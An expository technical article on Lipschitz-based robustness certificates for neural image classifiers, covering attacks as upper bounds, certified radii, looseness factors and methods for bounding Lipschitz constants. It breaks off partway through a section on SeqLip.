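# Tightness of Lipschitz-based robustness certificates for neural image classifiers

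## What a robustness certificate promises

A robustness certificate for an image classifier is a mathematical proof that no change to a particular image smaller than a stated size alters the class the classifier assigns to it. Lipschitz-based certificates derive this proof from a bound on how fast the classifier's outputs can change. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the smallest number L such that moving the input by a distance d changes the output by at most L times d. If L is small and one class scores well above the others on an image, that class must keep the highest score for some distance around the image, and a short calculation gives a distance within which the prediction cannot change. The calculated distance is usually shorter than the distance over which the prediction actually holds, and in some implementations the guarantee is false.

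### Images, scores and distances

An image classifier is a function that takes a list of pixel values and returns a score for each class. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has three values per pixel, so the list holds 3,072 numbers, which programs usually scale to lie between 0 and 1. A classifier for ten kinds of object turns these numbers into ten scores and predicts the class with the highest. The margin is the highest score minus the second highest. Scores vary continuously with the pixel values, but the prediction changes abruptly at the decision boundary, where two classes tie for the highest score.

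For many neural networks this boundary lies very close to ordinary images. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network output a chosen wrong class, and named the resulting images adversarial examples. They altered pictures of various objects until AlexNet, a network for photographs, labelled them all "ostrich". The average distortion was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, too little for a person to notice. Random noise does much less damage, so testing with it is a poor way to measure the worst case. On handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the images hardly readable, yet 51% of the predictions were still correct, while adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%.

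The meaning of a radius depends on how the distance between images is measured. The Euclidean distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their values. The maximum-norm distance is the largest difference in any single value. A common Euclidean radius is 36/255, or about 0.141, where 255 is the number of steps between black and white in an ordinary image file. Within this radius, one value can change by 36 steps if all the others stay fixed, or all 3,072 values can change by about 0.65 of a step each. A maximum-norm radius of 2/255 allows every value to change by two steps at once, which is a Euclidean distance of about 0.43, or about three times 36/255.

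An image's true robust radius is its distance to the nearest point that the classifier labels differently. Computing this radius exactly is usually infeasible for a network of realistic size, but attacks give an upper bound on it and certificates give a lower bound.

### Attacks give an upper bound

An attack searches for an adversarial example. If it finds one at distance 0.3, the true robust radius is at most 0.3. If it finds none, there may be none, or the attack may have missed one.

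The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) studied in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. It needs a loss, a number that rises as the network's output moves away from the correct class, and it works in three steps:

1. Start at the image itself or at a random point within the permitted radius.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, and take a short step in the direction that raises the loss. Under the maximum norm, every value moves by the same amount α, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.
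3. If the step has left the permitted region, go to the nearest point inside it. Then repeat from step 2.

In symbols, with Π for the return to the permitted region, an iteration is

x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + α · sign ∇ₓ Loss(x_t, y) ),

where y is the correct class. Mądry and colleagues started the procedure from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they granted that isolated points with a much higher loss might exist.

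Their caution was justified, because PGD can fail for simple numerical reasons. If a network's scores are very large, the standard cross-entropy loss becomes so flat that its gradient rounds to zero, and the attack stays where it started. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, demonstrated this on a network for small colour photographs. When they divided all its scores by a constant, which doesn't change its predictions, the same attack measured its robustness much more accurately. Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs two self-tuning variants of PGD and two other kinds of attack, one of which needs no gradients. They tested it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported for all but two, and for 13 the drop exceeded 10%. Robust accuracy measured under attack can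 therefore fall when better attacks are developed.

### Certificates give a lower bound

A certifier is a program that either confirms that a classifier is robust at an image within a given radius or returns no certificate. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) defines a certifier as sound if it never certifies an input that is not robust. A program that never certifies anything is sound, so a useful certifier must also be tight, meaning that its certified radius, a proven lower bound, is close to the true robust radius. The Lipschitz certificate computes its radius by dividing the margin by a multiple of a Lipschitz constant L. Once L is known, this requires only one evaluation of the network.

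Given enough time, complete verifiers either prove robustness at the chosen radius or produce a counterexample. Many split the problem into cases according to which units of the network are active, bound the scores in each case, and split again where the bound is too weak. The number of cases can grow exponentially, and the problem is NP-complete for networks with ReLU units, the standard kind, which replace negative values with zero. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still call neural network verification an open problem. Their competition limits the time for each instance and caps the total at six hours per benchmark. A tool that runs out of time on an instance scores nothing for it. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines fast linear bounds with case-splitting.

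How well such tools perform depends heavily on the network and the distance. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) reports verified accuracies close to the upper bound from PGD on some challenging models. *SDP-CROWN* (2025), which deals with Euclidean perturbations, reports results for a convolutional network for handwritten digits on which 84% of the images survived an attack. Three verifiers of this family certified none of the images, with running times of about 300 seconds, while a naive Lipschitz bound certified 77% of the images in one second.

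Randomized smoothing, another alternative, replaces the classifier's prediction with a majority vote of its predictions on many noisy copies of the image, and certifies that vote. However, the guarantee holds only with a stated probability, and the sampling takes a lot of computation.

### Four accuracies and their order

A radius belongs to one image. To describe a whole network, researchers fix a radius and count test images in four ways:

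- Clean accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly.
- Empirical robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after a stated attack within the radius.
- True robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and for which no point within the radius changes the prediction.
- Certified robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and for which a certifier proves the same. Some papers call it verified robust accuracy.

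With a sound certifier, every image that counts as certified is truly robust. Every correctly classified image that is truly robust survives any attack, and every image that survives was correct to begin with. Hence

certified ≤ true ≤ empirical ≤ clean.

Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) state the first two of these inequalities in *LiST*, a paper on training networks under a Lipschitz constraint. The ordering holds only when the network, images, distance and radius are the same. One network in the paper has a certified accuracy of 55.89% at radius 36/255 and an accuracy of 47.45% under AutoAttack at radius 0.5. These figures don't contradict the ordering, because the radii differ.

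Suppose a network classifies 95 of 100 test images correctly, 72 of them survive an attack at some radius, and a sound certifier confirms 60 at the same radius. The true robust accuracy then lies between 60% and 72%. The network misclassifies 5 images without any attack, and the attack finds adversarial examples for another 23. The other 12 are undecided. A complete verifier with unlimited time might prove 8 of them robust and find counterexamples for the other 4. True robust accuracy would then be 68%, and the 12-point gap would consist of 8 points from the certifier's looseness and 4 from the attack's failure to find existing adversarial examples.

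Writers on certified robustness often refer to "the gap" without specifying which one. One such gap is the difference between a single network's certified and empirical accuracy, which is 12 points in the example. This gap limits how loose the certifier can be, since at most 12 robust images lack a certificate. A better certifier or a better attack can shrink the gap.

Another comparison is between the best certified network and the best adversarially trained one. Adversarial training, as Mądry and colleagues formulated it, trains the network on images that an attack has already perturbed. If such a network classified 80 of the 100 images correctly under the same attack, it would lead the certified network's 60 by 20 points. At most 12 of those points could come from a loose certifier. The other 8 are the difference between the two networks' accuracy under attack, 80 versus 72, which a tighter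 proof would not change.

The network's certified accuracy is 35 percentage points below its clean accuracy. Adversarial examples are already known for the images that make up 23 of those points, so certifying those images would be incorrect. Closing that part of the gap requires a different network.

### Stability, not correctness

A certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. In the tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out that a model that is confidently wrong about an image stays wrong throughout the certified neighbourhood. In the extreme case, a classifier that labels every input "cat" has an infinite robust radius everywhere, but its accuracy is 10% on a test set with ten equally common classes. Certified accuracy therefore counts only images that are both correctly classified and certified.

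The guarantee also holds only within the distance the certifier proved. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel leaves its meaning intact, but the shifted image can be much farther than 36/255 from the original. Mangal and colleagues address the objection that bounded perturbations are a poor model of real attackers, who face no such bound and often lack full control over the input. They defend this kind of robustness as a minimal requirement for security-critical uses, and they value certification because it ends the cycle in which each defence is broken by the next attack. They concede that few practitioners have adopted certified defences.

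### Datasets and radii

Most measurements of certified accuracy come from a handful of public image collections.

| Dataset | Images | Values per image | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits, 28 × 28, grey | 784 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | small photographs, 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 10 |
| CIFAR-100 | small photographs, 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 100 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | reduced photographs, 64 × 64, colour | 12,288 | 200 |
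| ImageNet | photographs, usually cropped to 224 × 224, colour | 150,528 | 1,000 |

Chiron and colleagues follow the custom of certifying at a Euclidean radius of 36/255 and attacking at 0.5 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. Under the maximum norm, the usual radii are 0.3 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10, both of which appear in *Beta-CROWN*. Attacks on CIFAR-10 often use 8/255, about 0.031. The MNIST radius is much larger because MNIST digits are nearly black and white, so they stay legible after a change of 0.3.

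### Reading fragility from the layers

Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" and, in the same paper, linked adversarial examples to Lipschitz constants. They treated a network as a chain of layers and analyzed how much each layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. A linear layer can stretch it by at most its spectral norm, the largest singular value of its matrix, and a ReLU never increases it. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the whole network.

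The Lipschitz bounds for AlexNet are 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the five convolutional layers and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the three fully connected ones. Their product is about 790,000. Pooling layers do not increase it, and the normalisation layers have a separate bound. This product would allow a change of Euclidean length 36/255 to move AlexNet's scores by more than 100,000, so it is too large to give a useful certificate.

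Szegedy and colleagues wrote that small bounds rule out adversarial examples, but large bounds do not prove that they exist. How small the bounds must be depends on the margin and on the radius one wants to certify. They suggested penalising each layer's bound during training. We cannot tell from the figure of 790,000 whether AlexNet really amplifies some small change that strongly, or whether multiplying the layers' worst cases overstates their combined effect.

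## From a Lipschitz constant to a certified radius

The Lipschitz certificate divides the margin by a multiple of the Lipschitz constant L. The multiple depends on the choice of distance, and in Euclidean distance it is √2:

certified radius = margin / (√2 · L).

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) proved this in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* for any network with a known upper bound L on its global Lipschitz constant, the constant that holds across all possible inputs. If the network ends in a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, the formula applies to the scores.

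### The Euclidean certificate

Let F(x) be the list of scores for image x, y the predicted class, M the margin and δ a perturbation. By the definition of L, adding δ to x moves F(x) by a Euclidean distance of at most L‖δ‖. Suppose that, after δ is added, some other class j scores at least as high as y.

1. At x, class y leads class j by at least M. At x + δ the lead is gone. If the score of y has fallen by a and the score of j has risen by b, then a + b ≥ M.
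2. These two changes alone move the list of scores by √(a² + b²). Changes in other scores can only add to the distance.
3. Among all a and b whose sum is at least M, the distance √(a² + b²) is smallest when both equal M/2, and it is then M/√2.
4. The scores have therefore moved by at least M/√2 and by at most L‖δ‖, so ‖δ‖ ≥ M/(√2 L).

Any strictly shorter perturbation leaves the prediction unchanged, but at exactly this length two classes can tie.

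With a margin of 0.8 and L = 4, the certified radius is 0.8/(4√2), or about 0.141, just above the customary test radius of 36/255. Multiplying all scores by 10 doesn't change the certified radius, because it multiplies both the margin and L by 10 and the radius depends only on their ratio.

Tsuzuku and colleagues started from the perturbation instead and showed that the margin at x + δ is at least M − √2 L‖δ‖. This also gives a lower bound on the margin left after a perturbation smaller than the certified radius.

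### Other distances

The p-norm of a list of numbers is the p-th root of the sum of their absolute values raised to the power p. Euclidean distance is the case p = 2, and the maximum norm is the limit as p grows. The proof barely changes. Step 2 uses (aᵖ + bᵖ)^(1/p) in place of √(a² + b²), and an equal split again gives the smallest value. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, state the result as

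certified radius = (2^(1/p) / 2) · M / L.

The factor in front is 1 for p = 1, 1/√2 for p = 2 and 1/2 for the maximum norm. It is 1/2 for the maximum norm because changing every pixel by at most ε changes every score by at most Lε, so the highest score can fall by Lε while another rises by Lε. Other papers write the factor as 2^(−1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1, or as 2^((1−p)/p).

L must refer to the same norm for images and scores, so a Euclidean constant can't be used in the maximum-norm formula. One can convert the Euclidean radius instead, but the result is much smaller. A change of ε in each of d pixels has Euclidean length ε√d, so a Euclidean radius r guarantees only r/√d in the maximum norm. Tsuzuku and colleagues certified a median Euclidean radius of 1.02 for a network on images of 28 × 28 pixels, which converts to 1.02/28, or about 0.036. They acknowledged that Kolter and Wong, who worked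 directly in the maximum norm, had certified a radius of 0.1 for more than 94% of examples with the same network.

### Where √2 is wasted

The factor √2 covers the case where the leader's score falls exactly as fast as the rival's rises. Consider a classifier whose input is a single positive number x and whose scores are x/√2 and −x/√2. A step of length d moves each score by d/√2, so the pair moves by d, and L = 1. The margin is √2 x, so the certified radius is x. This is exact, because the scores tie at 0, a distance x away.

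If the scores are instead x and 0, L is still 1 and the boundary is still at distance x, but the margin is x, so the certified radius is x/√2, about 29% too short. This is because the formula allows for a rise in the second score, which is constant here.

The remedy is to bound the score difference directly. For each rival j, let L_j be the Lipschitz constant of F_y − F_j. Then

certified radius = the smallest value of (F_y(x) − F_j(x)) / L_j over all rivals j.

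For scores x and 0, the difference is x and its constant is 1, which gives the exact radius x. For scores x/√2 and −x/√2, the difference and its constant are both larger by a factor of √2, so the radius is still x. The constant L_j is at most √2 L, so this pairwise certificate is never worse than the first formula. The survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) derives this inequality for the margin but then writes the two certificates as equal. The resulting radius is still safe, but the equality obscures that it can be smaller than the pairwise radius.

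The loss can exceed √2 by any amount. Adding the same function to every score leaves the predictions and score differences unchanged, but it can make L very large. For the scores 10x + x/2 and 10x − x/2, L is about 14.2, and the first formula certifies a radius of about x/20. The score difference is still x, which has Lipschitz constant 1, so the pairwise certificate remains exact.

Pairwise constants can be bounded with little extra computation in most networks, because the last layer is linear and computes each class score from a row of weights. If w_j is the row for class j and the layers below have constant L_sub, then L_j is at most L_sub · ‖w_y − w_j‖. Tsuzuku and colleagues also gave this version and used it in their experiments. With pairwise constants, a class other than the runner-up can set the radius. If the runner-up trails by 2 with a constant of 1, its quotient is 2, but a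 third class that trails by 3 with a constant of 3 has a quotient of 1 and so determines the certificate.

### Optimal when only L is known

Zhang and colleagues remark that their guarantee is tight when only the Lipschitz property is known. For any margin and any L, there is a function with Lipschitz constant L whose top two scores become equal at exactly the certified distance. The top score falls by half the margin, the second-highest rises by half the margin, and the other scores do not change.

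Two one-dimensional classifiers show why no formula can certify a larger radius from the same information. Suppose each has L = 1 and a margin of 1 at the current input. For scores x and 0, the boundary is at distance 1. For scores x/√2 and −x/√2, it is at distance 1/√2, about 0.71. A certifier that uses only the margin and L returns the same radius for both, so that radius can be at most 1/√2.

This optimality concerns the worst function with a given Lipschitz constant, and a particular network may be far from the worst. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* for networks that label every pixel of an image. Their certificate allows for every change to the scores of size up to Lε, but changing the image by at most ε cannot produce all of them. Certifying a larger radius requires more information about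 the network, such as how steeply its scores change near that image.

### Using the slope near one image

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) derived a local certificate in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, a year before the global formula of Tsuzuku and colleagues. It applies to classifiers whose scores have continuous gradients. Let g_j = F_y − F_j be the lead of class y over class j. Between x and x + δ, the lead changes by the integral of its slope along the straight line joining them. The slope in any direction is at most the size of the gradient, so the lead falls by at most ‖δ‖ times the largest gradient size on the line. Erasing the lead therefore requires ‖δ‖ to be at least g_j(x) divided by that maximum.

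The position of the line depends on the attacker's choice of δ, so Hein and Andriushchenko take the largest gradient in a whole ball of radius R around x. The conclusion then holds only for perturbations that stay in the ball, and the guarantee cannot exceed R:

certified radius = max over R of min{ R, min over j of g_j(x) / G_j(R) },

where G_j(R) is the largest size of the gradient of g_j within distance R of x. If p-norms measure the perturbation, the q-norm measures the gradient, with 1/p + 1/q = 1. For the maximum norm this is the sum of the absolute values of its components. A larger ball raises the cap R but may contain steeper places, which lower the quotient. A binary search finds the best compromise.

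Hein and Andriushchenko argued that an ideal robust classifier is nearly constant over large regions, with sharp transitions between them. A global Lipschitz constant reflects only the transitions, while a local one can be smaller in the flat region around an image. They tested this on networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 units and a smooth version of ReLU, computing the certificate once with a global bound on the gradient and once with a local bound. The table gives the average ratio of the global radius to the local radius. Dropout switches off random units during training, weight decay penalises large weights, and Hein and Andriushchenko's own cross-Lipschitz penalty discourages differences between the gradients of the class scores at the training images.

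| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Dropout | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Weight decay | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| Cross-Lipschitz penalty | 0.21 | 0.17 |

The local radius was larger in every case, by a factor of about 1.4 to 8. Hein and Andriushchenko concluded that global constants would be too coarse to be useful for deep networks. However, their local bound is practical only for shallow ones, because each added layer creates many more paths through the network to account for.

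Both columns contain computed upper bounds, so some of the advantage may come from a more careful calculation rather than from the network varying less near the input. Separating these effects requires knowing the true global constant.

### Three factors of looseness

For two classes, let g be the score difference, positive at x and zero on the boundary, and let r be the true robust radius. Three constants bound the steepness of g:

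- B is the upper bound that a program computes, for instance by multiplying the constants of the layers.
- L is the true global Lipschitz constant of g.
- L_x is the true constant on the ball around x that just reaches the boundary.

The certified radius is g(x)/B. Its shortfall against the true radius splits into a product:

r / (g(x)/B) = (B/L) · (L/L_x) · (L_x · r / g(x)).

The product is elementary arithmetic rather than a published theorem, though Tsuzuku and colleagues arranged the same quantities as a chain of inequalities. Every factor is at least 1. B/L exceeds 1 when the program overestimates the constant. L/L_x exceeds 1 when g is steeper somewhere far from x than near it. The last factor divides the steepest slope in the ball by g(x)/r, the average slope on the shortest path to the boundary. It exceeds 1 when g does not fall at its steepest rate along the whole path.

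For example, suppose a classifier takes a single number t as input and has its boundary at t = 0. The score difference has slope 2 up to t = 0.5, slope 0.4 from 0.5 to 6, and slope 4 beyond 6. At t = 2, the true radius is 2 and the score difference is 0.5 × 2 + 1.5 × 0.4 = 1.6. Suppose also that a program returns B = 12.

| Constant used | Value | Radius = 1.6 / constant | True radius / this radius |
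|---|---|---|---|
| Computed bound B | 12 | 0.133 | 15 |
| True global constant L | 4 | 0.4 | 5 |
| Constant L_x on the ball from 0 to 4 | 2 | 0.8 | 2.5 |

The three factors are 12/4 = 3, 4/2 = 2 and 2 × 2/1.6 = 2.5, and their product is 15. Computing the global constant exactly would remove the factor of 3, and using the exact local constant would also remove the factor of 2. The remaining factor of 2.5 comes from dividing by one slope when the actual slope varies.

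Hein and Andriushchenko's choice of R can recover part of that remainder. A ball of radius just under 1.5 around t = 2 contains only slopes of 0.4, for which the quotient is 4. This is larger than the cap R, so the certified radius is R, or almost 1.5. (Their theorem needs a continuous gradient, so one has to round the corners of g slightly.) This radius is nearly twice the 0.8 from the ball that reaches the boundary, because the smaller ball leaves out the steep stretch next to the boundary.

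With more than two classes, a fourth source of looseness is possible. The rival class with the nearest boundary may have a larger quotient than a more distant rival whose Lipschitz constant is overestimated, in which case the more distant rival sets the certified radius.

Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated the three factors for a small convolutional network, trained once normally and once with a loss that penalizes margins that are small relative to L.

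| Factor | Ordinary training | Margin training |
|---|---|---|
| Computed bound / global constant | 39.9 | 1.42 |
| Global constant / local constant | 1.13 | 1.02 |
| Attack distance / (margin / local constant) | 1.82 | 1.15 |

For the ordinary network, almost all the looseness came from overestimating the Lipschitz constant. Its median certified radius was 0.012, while the DeepFool attack found adversarial examples at a median distance of 0.97, about 80 times as far. Even with perfect local constants, the attack distance would have been 1.8 times the certified radius, and more than 2.4 times for an adversarially trained network. The margin-trained network had a median certified radius of 1.02, larger than the ordinary network's median attack distance, and its median ratio of attack distance to certified radius was 1.72.

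These are estimates, and some of their errors have a known direction. The constants are the largest gradients found by a search, so they may be too small, which would make the 39.9 too large. DeepFool may miss closer adversarial examples, which would make the attack distance too large. The constants cancel when the three factors are multiplied, so the total looseness depends only on the attack, and its true value is at most what the table implies.

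The small ratio of global to local constants seems to conflict with the gains of up to a factor of 8 that Hein and Andriushchenko reported. The two results come from different networks, and the gradient search may have missed steep regions far from any image. Hein and Andriushchenko also compared computed bounds, so their ratio includes any overestimation that the local calculation avoids. The two results would agree if much of the advantage of local methods came from calculating the bounds more accurately.

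Margin training did not make the certificate tight on a larger network. Tsuzuku and colleagues trained a 16-layer residual network on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photos. They guaranteed a radius above 0.029 for more than half of the test images. Under attack at a Euclidean distance of 0.5, the same network still classified 55% of the images correctly, so the median attack distance was at least 17 times that guarantee. Part of this gap may be due to a weak attack, which ran for 100 iterations from a single starting point.

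### Classifiers with an exact certificate

For a linear classifier the gradient of every score difference is the same everywhere. The local constant therefore equals the global one, and the score difference falls at its steepest rate all the way along the shortest path to the boundary. With scores ⟨w_j, x⟩, the sums of the pixel values weighted by w_j, Hein and Andriushchenko note that the pairwise certificate

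min over j of ⟨w_y − w_j, x⟩ / ‖w_y − w_j‖_q

equals the true robust radius.

This holds if pixel values can be any numbers. Real images have values between 0 and 1, and the nearest point on the boundary may lie outside that range. For example, suppose an image has two pixels with values 0.8 and 0, and the score difference is their sum minus 0.4. The boundary is 0.28 away, but the nearest point on it has a pixel value of −0.2. The nearest boundary point that is a valid image is (0.4, 0), at distance 0.4. Many pixels of an MNIST digit are at or near 0 or 1, so the limits on pixel values can matter there. For linear classifiers, Hein and Andriushchenko gave a fast algorithm that finds the smallest valid change exactly.

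Nonlinear classifiers can have exact certificates too. Zhang and colleagues consider a set of labelled points, with two possible labels and every coordinate equal to 0 or 1. The score for a label is minus the maximum-norm distance to the nearest point with that label, so the scores have Lipschitz constant 1. Any two different points in the set are at distance 1, so at each point the correct label scores 0, the other scores −1, and the margin is 1. This gives a certified radius of 1/2. The scores tie halfway between two oppositely labelled points, at distance 1/2 from each, so the certified radius equals the true one.

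In Euclidean distance, the corresponding construction for two classes is the signed distance, which is the distance from x to the nearest point with the other label, taken as positive for one class and negative for the other. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) gives a short proof that this function is 1-Lipschitz. If x and z have the same label, one can travel from x to the other class by way of z, so their distances to it differ by at most ‖x − z‖. If the labels differ, the segment between x and z crosses the boundary, and the distances from x and z to the crossing point add up to ‖x − z‖, so the signed distances differ by at most that amount.

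If a classifier's score difference is the signed distance to its decision boundary, then g(x) = r and L = 1, so the certificate g(x)/L equals r at every input. Every two-class decision boundary has a signed distance, so an exact certificate is possible in principle however complicated the boundary is. The looseness comes from the scores the network assigns on either side of the boundary.

Replacing the signed distance s with its cube can shrink the certified radius without changing the boundary or any prediction. If s ranges from −1 to 1, the slope of s³ reaches 3. At an input where s = 0.5, the new score difference is 0.125, so the certified radius is 0.125/3, or about 0.042. The true radius is still 0.5, 12 times as large.

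In their tutorial, Brau and colleagues describe the same relationship through gradients. Any 1-Lipschitz score difference is at most the distance to the boundary, and it underestimates that distance wherever it grows more slowly than the distance does. A smooth function whose gradient has length exactly 1 in a region containing the boundary equals the signed distance near the boundary. Farther away, this equality can fail because the signed distance has kinks. For example, if one class occupies the interval from −1 to 1, its signed distance at t is 1 − |t|, which has a kink at 0, where both ends are equally near.

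Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2023) built an architecture around this property in *Robust-by-Design Classification via Unitary-Gradient Neural Networks*. They wanted a classifier that outputs an input's distance from the boundary instead of a probability, because methods that search for the closest adversarial example are too slow to use during operation. The unitary-gradient network computes such an output in a single evaluation, though their experiments indicate that the output only approximates the signed distance. As long as the gradient's length never exceeds 1, an output smaller than the true distance is still a valid certificate, but not an exact one.

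*Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) applies the idea to deciding whether an input belongs to a given data distribution. This task has no second class to measure distance from, so the method creates an artificial distribution that fills the rest of the input space, leaving a gap of width 2ε around the data. A 1-Lipschitz network then learns to separate the data from the artificial points, and with a suitable loss the optimal solution is the signed distance. A trained network only approximates that optimum, so its certificates may still be shorter than the true distances.

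## Bounding the Lipschitz constant of a trained network

Ordinary training does not compute a network's Lipschitz constant L, so certifying the network requires computing an upper bound on L from its weights. A bound that is ten times too large makes every certified radius ten times too small.

### The product bound

The product bound, which Szegedy and colleagues computed for AlexNet, follows from a rule for chains of functions. Suppose f has Lipschitz constant L_f and g has L_g. Then for any two inputs x and x′,

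‖g(f(x)) − g(f(x′))‖ ≤ L_g ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L_g L_f ‖x − x′‖,

so applying f and then g gives a function with constant at most L_g L_f. Biases cancel in the difference between two outputs, so a linear layer Wx + b contributes only its spectral norm ‖W‖, and each ReLU contributes a factor of 1. For a network with K linear layers and ReLUs between them, this gives

L ≤ ‖W_K‖ · … · ‖W_1‖.

The power method computes the spectral norm of a matrix W. It starts from a random vector v, replaces it with WᵀWv, rescales it to length 1, and repeats. The vector turns towards the direction that W stretches most, and ‖Wv‖ approaches the spectral norm from below. A convolution is also a linear map, but its matrix is usually too large to write out. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, avoid the matrix by computing WᵀWv as the gradient of ½‖Wv‖² with respect to v, which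 standard deep-learning software does automatically.

The AutoLip algorithm extends the product bound to any network built from differentiable operations. Where the network adds the outputs of two paths, AutoLip adds their bounds. A residual block, which outputs x + h(x), therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 + L_h, where L_h is the bound for h. This rule ignores cancellation. If h(x) = −x, it gives a bound of 2, even though the block always outputs 0.

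Activation functions can also loosen the bound. Scaman and Virmaux use a Lipschitz constant of 1 for all the common ones. This is exact for ReLUs, but Luo and colleagues prove that the sigmoid's constant is 1/4. Using 1 for the sigmoid still gives a valid upper bound, but each sigmoid layer multiplies the product by an unnecessary factor of four.

### Where the product loses tightness

Around almost every input, a ReLU network is a linear function. Each ReLU is either on, with slope 1, or off, with slope 0. If D_k is the diagonal matrix of these slopes after layer k, the network's matrix near x is

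J(x) = W_K D_{K−1} W_{K−1} … D_1 W_1,

and L is the largest spectral norm of J(x) over all inputs. The product bound replaces the norm of this product with the product of the norms. Scaman and Virmaux point out that the two are equal only if the direction that one layer stretches most comes out of the ReLUs pointing exactly in the direction that the next layer stretches most. ReLUs can do little to bring this about, since each of them only passes on or blocks one component.

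The absolute value is a small example. One can write it as a network with two hidden units:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The first layer maps x to the pair (x, −x), and the second layer adds the two values. Each layer has spectral norm √2, so the product of the norms is 2, but the true Lipschitz constant is 1. The first layer's output always lies along (1, −1), which is perpendicular to (1, 1), the direction the second layer stretches most. The two values would cancel without the ReLUs, but one ReLU always outputs zero, so the slope is 1 or −1.

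These losses multiply across layers. If the product bound loses a factor of 1.2 at each layer, it is about 6.2 times too large after ten layers and about 9,100 times too large after fifty.

Scaman and Virmaux calculated how much the product bound overestimates the Lipschitz constant of an idealised network in which each layer has one dominant singular value and the dominant directions of neighbouring layers are random and independent. Let u be the direction in which one layer's output is largest and v the direction that the next layer stretches most. The overlap between them is Σ σᵢuᵢvᵢ, where σᵢ is the slope of unit i. This overlap is largest when only the units with positive uᵢvᵢ are on, and its maximum tends to 1/π for wide layers, so each set of ReLUs reduces the constant by a factor of about π. A network with five linear layers has four sets of ReLUs, so its product bound is about π⁴,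 or 97, times too large. The calculation is only a guide for trained networks, because their directions are not independent and their other singular values are not negligible.

### Why the exact constant is hard to compute

A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ on/off patterns, each with its own matrix J. Checking them all is possible only for very small networks. Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing L is NP-hard even with a single hidden layer, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time for every network unless P = NP. Their proof turns a known hard problem into a question about a network:

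1. Given vectors h_1, …, h_n, choose numbers σ_1, …, σ_n between 0 and 1 that maximise Σ (h_iᵀσ)². This problem is NP-hard. The expression is convex, so it reaches its maximum where every σ is 0 or 1.
2. Build a network whose first weight matrix has the columns h_1, …, h_n and whose output is the sum of the hidden units. If the ReLUs have slopes σ, the gradient of the output is (h_1ᵀσ, …, h_nᵀσ). Its squared length is the expression in step 1.
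3. The vectors are linearly independent, so for every on/off pattern some input produces it. The maximum in step 1 is therefore L².

An algorithm that computed L quickly would also solve the original problem quickly.

Approximating the Lipschitz constant is also hard. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) shows that, for the maximum norm and the 1-norm, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate within a factor of d^(1−c) for any c > 0, where d is the size of the network's description. This result assumes the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that the logic problem 3SAT cannot be solved in sub-exponential time. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) reports a stronger consequence of work by Froese and colleagues, that approximating the Lipschitz constant of three-layer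 ReLU networks within any constant or growing factor is NP-hard in every p-norm.

The same paper shows how the difficulty depends on the number of inputs, now written d. Let N be the length of the network's description. Under the exponential time hypothesis, no algorithm for two-layer networks runs in time N^k with k growing more slowly than d. This fits with practice, where grid search works well with two inputs but is infeasible with the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit.

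These theorems concern worst-case networks. An algorithm could still give good bounds on the networks people actually train, but it could not guarantee good bounds for every network.

### SeqLip

SeqLip, also by Scaman and Virmaux, improves on the product bound by accounting for how neighbouring layers align. It first lets every ReLU slope take any value between 0 and 1, including combinations that no input produces. This can only raise the maximum, so the result is still an upper bound.

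The layers are still coupled, so SeqLip separates them with the singular value decomposition W_k = U_k Σ_k V_kᵀ, in which U_k and V_k only rotate or reflect and Σ_k does the stretching. It assigns half of each inner layer's stretching, Σ_k^(1/2), to the ReLUs before the layer and half to the ReLUs after it. The bound is then a product with one factor for each set of ReLUs:

max over σ of ‖ Σ_{k+1}^(1/2) V_{k+1}ᵀ diag(σ) U_k Σ_k^(1/2) ‖.

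The first and last linear layers have ReLUs on only one side, so their Σ is used in full. With up to about 20 units in a layer, a program can try every combination of zeros and ones. For larger layers, a greedy version uses gradient ascent, which can miss the maximum, so its result is an estimate and not a guaranteed upper bound.

For |x|, the slope is σ₁ − σ₂, whose largest absolute value is 1, so SeqLip is exact. Now change one sign in the network:

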